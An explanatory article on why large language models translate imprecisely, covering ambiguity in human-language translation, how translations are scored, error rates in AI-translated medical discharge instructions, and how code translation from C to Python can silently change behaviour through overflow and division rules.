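# Why large language models translate imprecisely, and whether that is a feature or a defect in code translation

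## What counts as a correct translation of a sentence and of a program

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. People use LLM chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to translate between human languages and, increasingly, to translate programs from one programming language to another. Readers judge a translated sentence by its meaning, tone and fluency, whereas a translated program has to behave correctly when it runs.

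### How a language model produces a translation

The model works in tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rarer word, a bracket. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, either the likeliest or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The translation grows in this way until the model produces a token that marks the end. If x is the source text and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the translation, the probability of the whole translation is a product:

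P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor measures how likely a token is to come next, not whether the finished text means the same as the source. A faithful continuation is usually also a likely one, because the training text contains many faithful translations and developers train the models further by rewarding answers that people prefer or code that passes tests. But the procedure doesn't guarantee a faithful translation, and where the software draws tokens at random, the same request can produce different code on two runs.

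Many current systems work as agents in which the model writes a translation, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. This catches many mistakes, but the evidence that the translation is correct comes from running the program, so it covers only the inputs that a person or the model chose to test.

### Judging a translated sentence

French speakers say *il pleut des cordes*, literally "it is raining ropes". "It's pouring", "it's raining cats and dogs" and "heavy rain is falling" are all reasonable English translations, and all are better than the literal one. The choice between them depends on whether the text is a novel or a weather bulletin. This sentence has no single right translation and no mechanical test for one, so people have to read the candidates and judge.

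Professional annotators do this judging at the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) compared 60 systems. For most of the 15 language pairs that people assessed, annotators marked the parts of each translation they thought wrong. The human reference translations reached the top group for only six of the 15 pairs. A reference is therefore one of several good translations, and a machine translation that differs from it isn't necessarily wrong.

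What counts as a translation error depends partly on the translation's purpose. For two of the pairs, the annotators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a catalogue of translation errors. An early version at W3C, the web standards body, has eight main categories, including accuracy, fluency, terminology and style. Evaluators choose how many to check, and for some uses accuracy and fluency are enough.

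Even with a catalogue to work from, annotators disagree about which parts of a translation are wrong. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation (2026)* reports an F1 score of only 0.36 between separate rounds of human annotation, where 1 means complete agreement on which stretches were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, matched the human rounds slightly less well, at 0.33. The low agreement between humans suggests that there is no sharp line between a correct and an incorrect translation of a sentence. Their judgements can still be useful, because people who disagree about where an error is may agree on which of two translations is better.

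### Observable behaviour, equivalence and refinement

The standard for programs is sharper, and computer scientists have worked it out in detail for compilers. It starts from *observable behaviour*, which is everything a program does that an outsider can detect, including its outputs, the files it writes, the errors it raises and its exit status (a number it returns to the operating system when it stops). Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. There, a program's behaviour consists of a record of its input and output operations, and whether it stops, runs for ever, or "goes wrong" by attempting an invalid operation, such as an access beyond the end of an array. The names of variables and the order of internal steps do not count. Similarly, under the C standard's "as-if" rule, a compiled program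 need not operate the way the programmer wrote it, so long as its observable behaviour is the same, as Svoboda explains in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*.

Two programs are *semantically equivalent* if they show the same observable behaviour on every permitted input. Write S for the source program, T for the translation, D for the set of permitted inputs and O(P(x)) for the observable behaviour of a program P on input x. Then

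S ≡ T means that O(S(x)) = O(T(x)) for every x in D.

Here are two Python programs in three lines. The first two lines are one program, and the last line is the other.

```
total = 0
for i in range(n + 1): total += i

total = n * (n + 1) // 2
```

The loop adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n, and the formula calculates the same sum directly. They share hardly any text, yet if the only observable is the final value of `total`, they are equivalent for every whole number n from 0 upwards. They are not equivalent for n = −2, where the loop adds nothing and leaves 0, while the formula gives 1. So whether the two programs are equivalent depends on D. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, use a definition of this form and insist on fixing the permitted inputs, the observables and the assumptions about the outside world before comparing two programs. Otherwise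 one could explain away any disagreement between the programs by changing these limits afterwards.

The choice of observables matters as much. The loop takes far longer than the formula when n is large, but most definitions ignore the difference. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that this would be a mistake for cryptographic code, because an attacker can sometimes work out a password from small differences in running time. The firm has extended a widely used compiler framework so that it also preserves constant running time.

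Equivalence turns out to be too strict in one respect. A source language may leave some points open. In C, if a program computes `f() + g()` and both functions print something, the standard does not fix which of them runs first, so the program has two permitted outputs. A compiler picks one order, and the compiled program then has fewer behaviours than its source. Nobody would call this an error, and Leroy accordingly rejects exact equality as "too strong to be usable". The looser relation is *refinement*: the translation does only what the source allows, and may settle points that the source left open. With Beh(P) for the set of all behaviours that a program P may show,

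T refines S means that Beh(T) ⊆ Beh(S).

*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) applies the same definition to translations from C into Rust. Refinement can hold in only one direction. A translation that always calls `f` first refines the C program above, but a C program that may call either function first does not refine a source that must call `f` first. If two programs refine each other, they have the same set of behaviours and are equivalent.

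### Undefined behaviour

For some operations, the C standard sets no result at all, not even a choice between permitted ones, and calls this *undefined behaviour*. Examples are writing past the end of an array and signed integer overflow, where a calculation with a signed whole number (one that may be negative) gives a result too large for the space reserved for it. These gaps are mostly deliberate. Svoboda explains that if the standard required an error for every write outside an array, each write would need a check while the program runs, making C programs slower and C compilers more complicated.

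The gaps also give compilers room to optimise. Svoboda's example is the statement `x = (x * 4) / 4`. If x is an *unsigned* 32-bit number (one that cannot be negative) with the value 2,000,000,000, multiplying by 4 overflows and wraps round to 3,705,032,704, and dividing by 4 leaves 926,258,176. The standard defines this wrapping, so a compiler must preserve it. If x is signed, the compiler may assume that overflow never happens, cancel the two operations and leave x unchanged. By the same reasoning, many compilers delete the test in `if (x + 1 > x)`, which programmers have tried to use to guard against overflow.

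The result of an undefined operation depends partly on luck. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* gives the example of a short program that writes to the third element of a two-element array. The write may land in unused memory, in which case the program finishes normally. It may overwrite the address where execution should continue after the main function, with unpredictable effects. Or the compiler may remove the write because nothing uses the value.

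In the formal definition of refinement that Kim and colleagues use, a program that reaches an undefined operation may show any behaviour from then on. Beh(S) then contains every possible continuation, including whatever T does after that point. A Rust program that stops there with a clear error message formally refines the C source, and so does one that deletes the user's files. Refinement constrains a translation only up to the undefined operation, so it can't be used to judge which behaviour would be sensible afterwards.

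### Compilers, transpilers and the reasons for translating code

A *compiler* usually translates code from a language that people write into a lower-level one that a processor can execute. A *transpiler* is a rule-based program that translates source code into another language at about the same level, for instance from TypeScript into JavaScript. By 1978 Intel offered one that converted programs for its 8080 processor to run on the 8086, though users reported that it was not very reliable.

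If a compiler unintentionally changes what a program does, everyone agrees that the compiler has a bug. Trail of Bits sees the main difference between compilers and LLMs as that compilers are supposed to preserve meaning, while LLMs come with no such guarantee. This contrast is fair for compilers but needs some care with transpilers. Fixed rules make correctness provable in principle, yet according to Kim and colleagues, nobody has formally verified any existing C-to-Rust translator, whether rule-based or LLM-based. Fixed rules do make errors consistent. A wrong rule produces the same fault wherever it applies, and a programmer who finds the fault can repair the rule, whereas an LLM may translate a construction correctly in one function and incorrectly in the next.

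C2Rust, a transpiler from C to Rust, stays close to the original code and produces *unsafe Rust*, which is code in marked sections where the compiler does not enforce all of Rust's memory rules. Turning this into *idiomatic* Rust, the kind experienced Rust programmers write, takes further work, much of it by hand. An LLM can restructure the program as it translates and write readable, idiomatic Rust directly, but this freedom also lets it change what the program does.

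Some owners translate a working program because programmers who know its language are increasingly hard to find. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark of how well models do this work, gives the example of COBOL, a decades-old language that still runs core transaction systems at many of the largest banks, insurers and government agencies. These institutions spend heavily on moving to languages such as Java. Other owners want a faster program or better tools. People usually translate C for memory safety. C lets a program read or write memory it should not touch, a common source of security holes, and Rust's compiler rejects most code that could do so.

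### Why nobody can check every translation automatically

No tool can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no procedure can decide, for all programs, whether a program has a given property of behaviour, unless every program has the property or none does. Equivalence to a fixed program is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's result applies to it.

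No tool can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P silently and then prints "done". This second program is equivalent to the one-line program that just prints "done" if and only if P eventually stops. A tool that decided equivalence could therefore also decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

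Rice's theorem is about procedures that work for *all* programs, so particular pairs may still be easy to check. For example, school algebra settles the case of the loop and the formula above. In practice, people use tests, run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results (*differential testing*), or try to prove that a particular translation refines its source (*translation validation*). A tool for such proofs must sometimes fail to verify a correct translation, and Leroy's rule is that it should then withhold approval.

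Running a program and its translation gives evidence only about the inputs tried. *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries (2026)* describes a system that translates functions from Go into Rust and compares the two versions on inputs recorded from the project's own tests. The paper states that agreement on those inputs does not establish full semantic equivalence.

Bug fixing, a neighbouring task, provides good evidence that code can often pass its tests and still behave differently from a reference version. Kachroo and colleagues took 331 fixes that AI agents had written for real software projects, all of which passed the projects' tests, and compared each with the benchmark's reference fix. Their LLM-based tool flagged 109 as behaving differently, and running the code confirmed the difference in 94 cases, or 28.4% of the total. The true share could be higher, since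 the tool may have missed some. However, a difference from the reference fix need not be harmful, and bug fixes are not translations, so the figure does not carry over directly.

### Pass rate and exact reproduction

Work on code translation often uses two measures of success that are easy to confuse. The *pass rate* is the share of tests that a translated program passes. *Exact reproduction* means the program passes every test in the suite. A program that passes 199 of 200 tests has a pass rate of 99.5% but is not an exact reproduction.

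On whole programs, the two measures can rank models differently. Vals AI had models translate 30 command-line programs into four other languages each and graded the 120 translations with tests the models never saw. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average pass rate of 67.5% but reproduced none of the programs exactly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 60.1% and reproduced six exactly.

The right measure depends on how the translation will be used. A team that will keep repairing it may care most about the pass rate, which indicates roughly how much work remains. A team that wants to replace the old program immediately needs something closer to exact reproduction. Epoch AI, a research group, uses the stricter standard in MirrorCode, a related benchmark in which a model must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. A task counts as solved only if every test passes with identical output.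 Passing every test still doesn't establish semantic equivalence, which covers every permitted input, not only those in the test suite.

All these measures treat a difference from the original as a loss, but sometimes it is not one. Suppose a C program overwrites its own memory when given a name that is too long, and its Rust translation stops with an error message instead. The two programs visibly behave differently on that input, but the translation still refines the source, and the owner may have paid for the translation to get this change. Kachroo and colleagues say that comparing a new program with the old one cannot show whether behaviour added by the new one is desirable. Judging that takes a specification, tests or a person who knows what the program is for. So when an LLM's translation departs from its source, is that a benefit or a fault, and by which standard: the source text,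 the old program's behaviour, or what its programmers intended?

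## Ambiguous sentences translated between human languages

Some departures from the source are unavoidable because the translator has to specify something the source leaves out. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026), a study of translation for a stated audience, includes the test sentence "I am glad that you agree." An English speaker can say this to a friend, a stranger or a roomful of people, but a French speaker has to choose between *tu*, for one person they know well, and *vous*, for a stranger or several people. The usual French word for "glad" also has to match the speaker's gender, as *content* (masculine) or *contente* (feminine).

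### What the translator has to add

Each of these French versions is right in some setting.

| French version | What it adds or drops |
|---|---|
| *Je suis content que vous soyez d'accord.* | Adds that the speaker is male, and is either being polite or talking to several people |
| *Je suis contente que tu sois d'accord.* | Adds that the speaker is female and knows the other person well |
| *Je me réjouis que vous soyez d'accord.* | Leaves the speaker's gender open, but sounds a little formal |
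| *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement.* | Drops the plain statement "I am glad"; adds familiarity and *finalement*, roughly "in the end" |

In the test set, the sentence comes from a sarcastic chat between two female friends. Without that information, Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, wrote *Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord*, which leaves the speaker's gender open and uses the formal *vous*. When the prompt described the chat, the model produced the last version in the table. That version is the least literal and suits the chat best, but it would be badly out of place in a letter from a bank.

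A translator can sometimes keep an ambiguity. "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected" doesn't make clear whose proposal it was, and neither does the French *Ravi a dit à Mohan que sa proposition avait été rejetée*. A version with *la proposition de Mohan* ("Mohan's proposal") reads just as well but adds a claim the English writer didn't make. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026), which the English sentence comes from, argues that a faithful translation should keep an ambiguity where the target language has a natural way to do so. Where the target language's grammar rules that out, the paper accepts several translations as equally compatible with the source.

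Job titles often fall under the second rule. "The engineer arrived late" becomes *El ingeniero llegó tarde* in Spanish if the engineer is a man and *La ingeniera llegó tarde* if she is a woman. *Alguien del equipo de ingeniería llegó tarde* ("someone from the engineering team arrived late") avoids the choice, but it adds a team that the English doesn't mention and no longer refers to a particular engineer.

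A translator's choice can fit the English sentence and still be wrong about the engineer, because the person who wrote "the engineer" usually had somebody in mind. The choice may look like refinement, as when a C compiler picks the order of two function calls, but the compiler can't make a mistake by picking either order.

An idiom's meaning differs from the literal meaning of its words. "That was the last straw" normally means that someone's patience has run out, and the French equivalent is *c'est la goutte d'eau qui fait déborder le vase*, "it's the drop that makes the vase overflow". *Là, c'en était trop* ("that was too much") keeps the meaning but not the image. *C'était la dernière paille* is wrong unless the speaker means actual straws, as the words "we need more" show in the title *That was the last straw, we need more* (2023). If a joke depends on both meanings, French may have no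 equivalent, and the translator has to substitute another joke or explain the original. *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026), which collects such sentences in several languages, found that the quality of a translation depends on choosing a suitable way to compensate as well as on fidelity to the source.

In ordinary text, this imprecision mostly helps. A model that picks among likely continuations can choose from many acceptable translations, and the surrounding text usually shows which meaning the writer intended. Readers can also work out the meaning despite small errors. A friend addressed with the formal *vous* in a chat will find it odd but still understand the message.

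### Literal and free translation

Before LLMs, most machine translation came from neural systems trained specifically on sentences paired with their translations. These systems had a reputation for staying close to the source's wording. *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?* (Raunak, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) compared them with OpenAI's GPT models, measuring how closely each translation's words and word order corresponded to the source's. The GPT models' translations out of English tended to be less literal, with similar or better quality scores. The difference was largest for sentences with idioms. In the "last straw" study of the same year, ChatGPT did 2.92 percentage points worse on figurative sentences than on literal ones, and Google's PaLM 2 did 4.85 points worse. The gap was much wider for the dedicated translation systems.

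Those models are now old, and a larger comparison gives a less uniform picture. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, used 960 English passages with professional translations into 54 languages and regional varieties. They had two dedicated systems and six LLMs translate the same passages, then scored every translation on an index of literalness:

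index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Each x is one measure of similarity between source and translation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within a language pair. The measures include the order of parts of speech, the share of words that have a counterpart in the other text, and a separate neural network's estimate of similarity in meaning. To set the weights w, which add up to 1, the researchers translated idioms both literally and naturally. For example, they translated "stop beating around the bush" as *arrête de battre autour du buisson* and as *arrête de tourner autour du pot* ("stop going around the pot"). The more often the literal version scored higher on a measure, the larger that measure's weight.

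Human translators scored 0.582, the least literal result in ordinary use. Meta's NLLB, the dedicated translation system, scored 0.615 and 0.619 in its two sizes. The larger Gemma 4 model came fairly close to the humans at 0.594, but Alibaba's Qwen 3 models scored between 0.611 and 0.623, about the same as NLLB. So an LLM does not necessarily translate more freely than a dedicated system. All the source texts were in English, so results may differ for other source languages.

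Drawing tokens at random, instead of searching for the most likely sentence, can make the wording freer. It lowered the larger NLLB model's index from 0.615 to 0.583, almost exactly the human level. But it also raised the model's average error score from 6.9 to 13.3 on MetricX, an automatic measure that runs from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). Because a mistranslation also resembles its source less, the index alone can't separate free translations from wrong ones. Marmonier and colleagues therefore calculated it only for translations with a MetricX score of 5 or lower. Random drawing thus produces natural-sounding translations, but also many more bad ones.

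Repeated revision has a similar effect on wording. When the researchers asked the Gemma 4 models to keep improving their own translations, the index fell to between 0.525 and 0.535 by the fifth version, well below the human level. The larger model's average error score rose from 3.5 in the first version to 4.1 in the fifth, though not every passage had five versions.

Freedom and accuracy can also be measured separately. Kocmi and colleagues describe an extra analysis in which one researcher checked 40 documents translated from English into Serbian. The researcher marked errors, and also passages that departed from the English wording but kept its full meaning and sounded completely natural. GemTrans had the most of these free passages, which made up 5.67% of its words, compared with about 4.2% for the human translator. Errors made up 9.6% of its words, but many were wrong endings or agreement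 mistakes, which a Serbian reader can often mentally correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer of the free passages, at around 3.5%, and a lower error rate than the human translation. This suggests that a free translation need not be careless, though it is one person's judgement on a small sample.

### How people and software score a translation

The oldest automatic measures score a translation by how much it overlaps with a human reference. BLEU compares sequences of words, and chrF compares sequences of characters. Suppose the source is "I have other fish to fry today" and the reference uses the French idiom about whipping cats, *J'ai d'autres chats à fouetter aujourd'hui*. The literal *J'ai d'autres poissons à frire aujourd'hui* is a bad translation because it sounds like a remark about cooking, but it shares four of its six words with the reference. A good translation, *J'ai autre chose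 à faire aujourd'hui* ("I have something else to do today"), shares only three.

Learned metrics such as COMET are neural networks trained on human ratings. They can recognise a paraphrase, and COMET uses the source sentence as well as a reference translation. Gain and colleagues tested which affects the score more by pairing good translations with an unrelated source or an unrelated reference. For German to English, the average score fell from 0.890 to 0.846 with the wrong source and to 0.428 with the wrong reference. Across all language pairs, the wrong reference lowered the score more than ten times as much as the wrong source. COMET thus mostly measures whether a translation means the same as the reference, so if the reference resolves an ambiguity one way, an equally valid translation that resolves it differently may score lower.

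Developers can also train a system towards the metrics. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores for nearly every language pair. Its developers had used two such metrics as a training signal, and human annotators ranked it lower. The gap was widest for Egyptian Arabic, where it led the automatic ranking but human annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that metrics without information about the target language tend to miss. LLMs can also judge translations. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that large LLMs were strong at ranking whole systems, while older metrics that use a reference translation did better on individual passages.

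WMT therefore still relies on people for its main results. Annotators who use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) give each error a category and a severity, minor or major, and a formula turns these marks into a score. If a major error subtracted five points and a minor error one, a passage with one major and two minor errors would score −7. For most language pairs, WMT used a simpler version, Error Span Annotation, in which annotators mark minor and major errors without categories and then score the passage from 0 to 100.

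The table gives some of the 2025 results. Each error count is an average per passage over all the translations that people assessed, including those from weak systems. The passages are typically 95 to 145 words long.

| From English into | Minor errors | Major errors | Best system's score | Human translation's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.8 | 0.3 | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 0.2 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
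| Chinese | 1.6 | 0.4 | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Czech | 2.2 | 1.0 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Russian | 1.8 | 0.9 | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Icelandic | 3.2 | 1.7 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Maasai | 0.2 | 1.2 | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Different people annotated each language, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The organisers also deliberately chose difficult source texts. Even so, a major error in every passage or two is a lot for some of these languages. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Kocmi and colleagues call the machine output largely unusable, and systems often answered in Swahili. The human translation scored no better, and annotators agreed poorly with each other, so the Maasai scores may partly reflect annotation problems.

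The 2026 findings came out in October, according to the reference list of *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models. They do not continue the 2025 series directly, because the organisers changed the method. WMT planned a contrastive evaluation, in which annotators judge competing translations against each other, and planned to have people assess every system, so that automatic scores would no longer decide which ones to drop. WMT (2026) also announced that any references for its metrics task would be machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed. A high overlap with such a reference may reflect similarity to other machine translations as much as quality.

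### Guesses that nobody notices

A reader of *El ingeniero llegó tarde* can't tell that the English left the engineer's gender open. One such guess may not matter much, but the guesses tend to be masculine. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translation, found that both models it tested mostly chose masculine forms where the English gave no clue. *Translate With Care* (2025) found that every system it analysed struggled with genderless source text. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, on the 2026 conference, lists a set of tests for male defaults in translation from Turkish, which has a single pronoun for "he" and "she".

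Gender bias is hard to measure in ambiguous sentences because they have no correct gender to check against. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) reports that, for Russian translations, the labelling software tagged masculine forms as "neutral", so systems that defaulted to the masculine appeared to do better on ambiguous sentences.

Context only partly resolves ambiguity about gender. Merx and colleagues used a benchmark in which the only clue to a person's gender is in the preceding sentence. Averaged over eight languages, the largest Gemma 3 model wrote the correct gender in 47.0% of cases when given the sentence alone, 67.5% when also given the paragraph, and 72.9% when an instruction stated the gender. The true figures are probably higher, because the scoring sometimes counts an unrelated article as a gender error.

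The same model's choice between formal and informal address depends partly on the setting. Without instructions, it used formal German in 78.0% of customer-service sentences that showed a choice, but in only 10.6% of sentences from casual chat. In French, however, it used formal address in 65.8% of the casual sentences. Telling the mid-sized Gemma 3 model about the audience and purpose raised its average suitability rating from 74.2 to 85.4 out of 100 across five languages. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the gain was 16.5 points for conversation but only 2.5 for how-to texts, where the default tone is usually fine.

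Another LLM gave these ratings, which agreed well with those of native speakers for French but only moderately for Khmer and Ukrainian. The LLM also rated how well each translation preserved the meaning. It scored the freer French translations 2.4 points higher than the plain ones when it was given the instruction, and 2.3 points lower when it was not. Without being told the translation's purpose, it seems to have treated deliberate changes of wording as departures from the source.

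If the missing fact matters, a sensible human translator would ask the client for it or deliver both Spanish versions with a note. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models could often identify a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but rarely asked for clarification when they had to answer it. Extra background text made them even less likely to ask. Models may behave differently when translating, but a user who wants alternatives should probably request them explicitly. The user can add a one-line instruction such as "list anything the English leaves open", then supply the missing fact or choose between versions.

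### Medical instructions

Translations of medical, legal and safety texts can vary the wording as long as they preserve the meaning. For example, "Do not stop taking these tablets unless your doctor tells you to" can be freely translated as *N'arrêtez pas ces comprimés sans l'accord de votre médecin* ("do not stop these tablets without your doctor's agreement"), and a patient who follows it will do the right thing. *Arrêtez ces comprimés si votre médecin vous le demande* ("stop these tablets if your doctor asks you to") is equally fluent but loses the prohibition, and the patient has no reason to doubt it. LLMs write so fluently that readers can easily miss such a loss of meaning and so fail to correct it.

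The 2025 study *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* measured how often such errors matter. Discharge instructions tell patients leaving hospital which medicines to take and when to seek help. Professional translators scored 148 sections in each of four languages without knowing whether a person or an AI system had translated them. The table gives the share of sections with errors that could affect a patient's care.

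| Language | AI translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

A patient receives a whole set of instructions, so the risk per patient is higher. At least one such error appeared in 88.2% of the AI-translated sets in Chinese and 97.1% of those in Somali. Professional translators also made such errors, in 58.8% of the Chinese sets and 32.4% of the Somali sets. Newer models may well do better, but the gap between Spanish and Somali shows that a system's results in the languages it handles best are a poor guide to its results in others.

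Hospitals often provide no translation. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites a finding that only 8% of US patients who preferred a language other than English received their discharge instructions in it. A Spanish machine translation with few serious errors is probably much better than an English page the patient can't read. But a Somali translation with a serious error in nearly every section could be worse than none, because the patient may act on the errors. A professional translator needs to check it before the patient goes home.

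## A one-line C function translated into Python

Program code looks much less ambiguous than an English sentence, but it can also leave out something that a translator has to specify. In December 2025, Trail of Bits gave the example of a C function that adds one to a whole number:

```
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

The essay's author asked three leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, to translate it into Python. All three gave the same answer:

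```
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
```

The two functions agree on almost every input. But a C `int` is usually 32 bits and can't hold a number above 2,147,483,647, so the C function's result doesn't fit when the input is that value. Python gives an integer as much memory as it needs, so the Python function returns 2,147,483,648. None of the models detected the difference.

### What the C programmer was relying on

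Whether the Python version is wrong depends on the C program the function belongs to. The table compares the two languages at the largest value n can have.

| C version | Largest n | C result | Python result | Plain `n + 1` in Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `int`, by the C standard alone | 2,147,483,647 | Undefined | 2,147,483,648 | Permitted |
| `int`, with a compiler set to wrap around | 2,147,483,647 | −2,147,483,648 | 2,147,483,648 | Wrong |
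| `int`, with a compiler set to stop on overflow | 2,147,483,647 | An error | 2,147,483,648 | Wrong |
| `unsigned int` | 4,294,967,295 | 0 | 4,294,967,296 | Wrong |

Signed overflow is undefined behaviour, so anything the Python function does at that input refines the C source. By the C standard alone, the three models translated the function correctly. Returning the next whole number is also one of the mildest results the standard permits. GNU's *Signed Overflow Examples* describes a login routine that counts wrong passwords in an `int`. If an earlier bug lets the compiler deduce that the counter has overflowed, the standard allows it to omit the password check, so anyone can log in.

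Many C programmers rely on what their compiler does, whatever the standard says. The widely used compiler GCC has an option, `-fwrapv`, that makes signed overflow wrap around reliably, as GNU's *Practical Advice for Signed Overflow Issues* explains. The result then jumps from the top of the range to the bottom, −2,147,483,648. (Trail of Bits imagines a developer whose compiler "wraps to zero", but only an unsigned number does that.) Another part of the program may test for a negative result to detect the jump, and with the plain Python version that test never succeeds. A faithful translation has to do the wrapping itself:

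```
def increment(n):
    return (n + 1 + 2**31) % 2**32 - 2**31
```

Another GCC option, `-ftrapv`, makes the program raise an error on overflow. A faithful translation of that program should raise one too.

An unsigned 32-bit number can go up to 4,294,967,295, so C and Python give the same result at 2,147,483,647. They differ at the new maximum, where C returns 0. According to GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow*, the C standard guarantees this result, so the plain Python is wrong here. Writing `(n + 1) % 2**32` corrects it.

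The value of n may also never get near the limit. If n is a page number, all the signed versions give the same result for every value the program will handle, and plain `n + 1` is the best translation because it is the easiest to read. But a translator can't tell from the function what n represents.

### Programs that depend on overflow

Some well-known C code depends on wraparound. GNU's examples include the random-number function from the 1979 edition of Unix, which multiplies a stored value by 1,103,515,245, adds 12,345 and returns 15 bits from the middle of the result. A literal Python translation produces the same random numbers, because the upper part of the stored value, which C discards, never affects those 15 bits. But in Python the stored value grows by about 30 bits with every call, so the program keeps getting slower.

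Another of GNU's examples would give wrong output if translated literally. In a 2012 version of the GNU C Library, the function `mktime` adds seconds to a time and checks whether the result moved in the wrong direction. For example, if adding a positive number of seconds gives an earlier time, the sum has overflowed and the function reports an error. Python integers don't overflow, so the check would never find an error, and the translated function would return times that the C version rejects.

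COBOL has a decimal version of the problem. *IRONPROOF* (2026), which describes a tool that translates COBOL into Python, includes a test program that computes 105 for a variable with room for two digits. COBOL drops the leading digit, while Python keeps 105. The tool's main equivalence check misses the difference because it assumes numbers have no size limit, so the tool also has a separate overflow check. *IRONPROOF* treats such an overflow as a hidden bug that the migration should expose, not reproduce. That is probably right for a bank balance but would be wrong for the Unix random-number function.

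### Dividing −7 by 2

With division, the two languages already differ on small numbers. C discards the fractional part of a whole-number division, so `-7 / 2` is −3 and the remainder, `-7 % 2`, is −1. Python's whole-number division, `//`, rounds down, so `-7 // 2` is −4 and `-7 % 2` is 1. Each language is consistent with itself, since the quotient times 2 plus the remainder gives −7 in both:

(−3) × 2 + (−1) = −7

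(−4) × 2 + 1 = −7

In a 2010 post that PyCoder's Weekly reproduces, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, explained why the language's integer division rounds down. If the divisor is positive, rounding down means the remainder is never negative.

Modern C defines the result of this division, so a translation that returns −4 is wrong. Python offers three obvious ways to write it:

| Python | Result for a = −7, b = 2 | Drawback |
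|---|---|---|
| `a / b` | −3.5 | Doesn't give a whole number |
| `a // b` | −4 | Differs from C when exactly one of the numbers is negative and the division isn't exact |
| `int(a / b)` | −3 | Matches C here but can lose digits in large numbers |

The last version is safe for 32-bit numbers but not for 64-bit ones. Python's `/` keeps at most 53 bits of precision on most machines (Zadka and van Rossum, 2001, *PEP 238*), so 9,007,199,254,740,993 divided by 1 becomes 9,007,199,254,740,992.

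These errors are easy to miss because the program keeps running. In *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026) inspected 150 failed translations by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They list `%` with negative numbers as a prominent cause of silent failures. Rounding can also cause errors, since Python's `round(2.5)` gives 2, whereas C, C++ and Java typically round 2.5 to 3.

Sometimes the changed result is the one the programmer wanted. People often test whether a number is odd with `n % 2 == 1`. In C this fails for −7, because the remainder is −1, but the same line works in Python. *Integer division*, a 2026 proposal to the C++ standards committee, gives the example of sorting numbers into buckets of 1,000 by dividing. C++ puts −10 into bucket 0, along with everything from −999 to 999, though the programmer wanted bucket −1. A translation that uses Python's `//` would fix this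 without anyone noticing. The fix may be unwelcome if existing data already uses the old bucket numbers.

### Why models write the familiar line

Training on existing text rewards a model for predicting what people usually write. Python programmers often write `return n + 1` and rarely write the version with `2**31` in it. This stage of training does not penalize a translation that returns a different number at the edge of the range, because nobody runs the code.

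Developers do run the code when they train a model to pass tests, but this helps only if a test covers the edge case. Both the plain version and the wrapping version pass a suite that checks only 0, 5 and −3. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) describes a tool that found counterexamples for 18% of the programs that the tests in a common code-writing benchmark had accepted as equivalent to the reference solution.

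Similar syntax also makes models more likely to copy from the source. The symbols `+`, `/` and `%` exist in both languages and usually do the same job, so the matching symbol is often the most likely next token. *REMODEL-LLM* (2025), which tested small and now dated models on translation from C into Java, found cruder examples. Some models called C's memory functions `malloc` and `free`, which Java doesn't have. Another translated a C structure successfully but left out the truncation that C applies when a value is too big for its field. Rabbi and colleagues found that when a source program reserved huge arrays, all three models they tested tended to do the same in the target language, sometimes requesting more than 16 gigabytes of memory.

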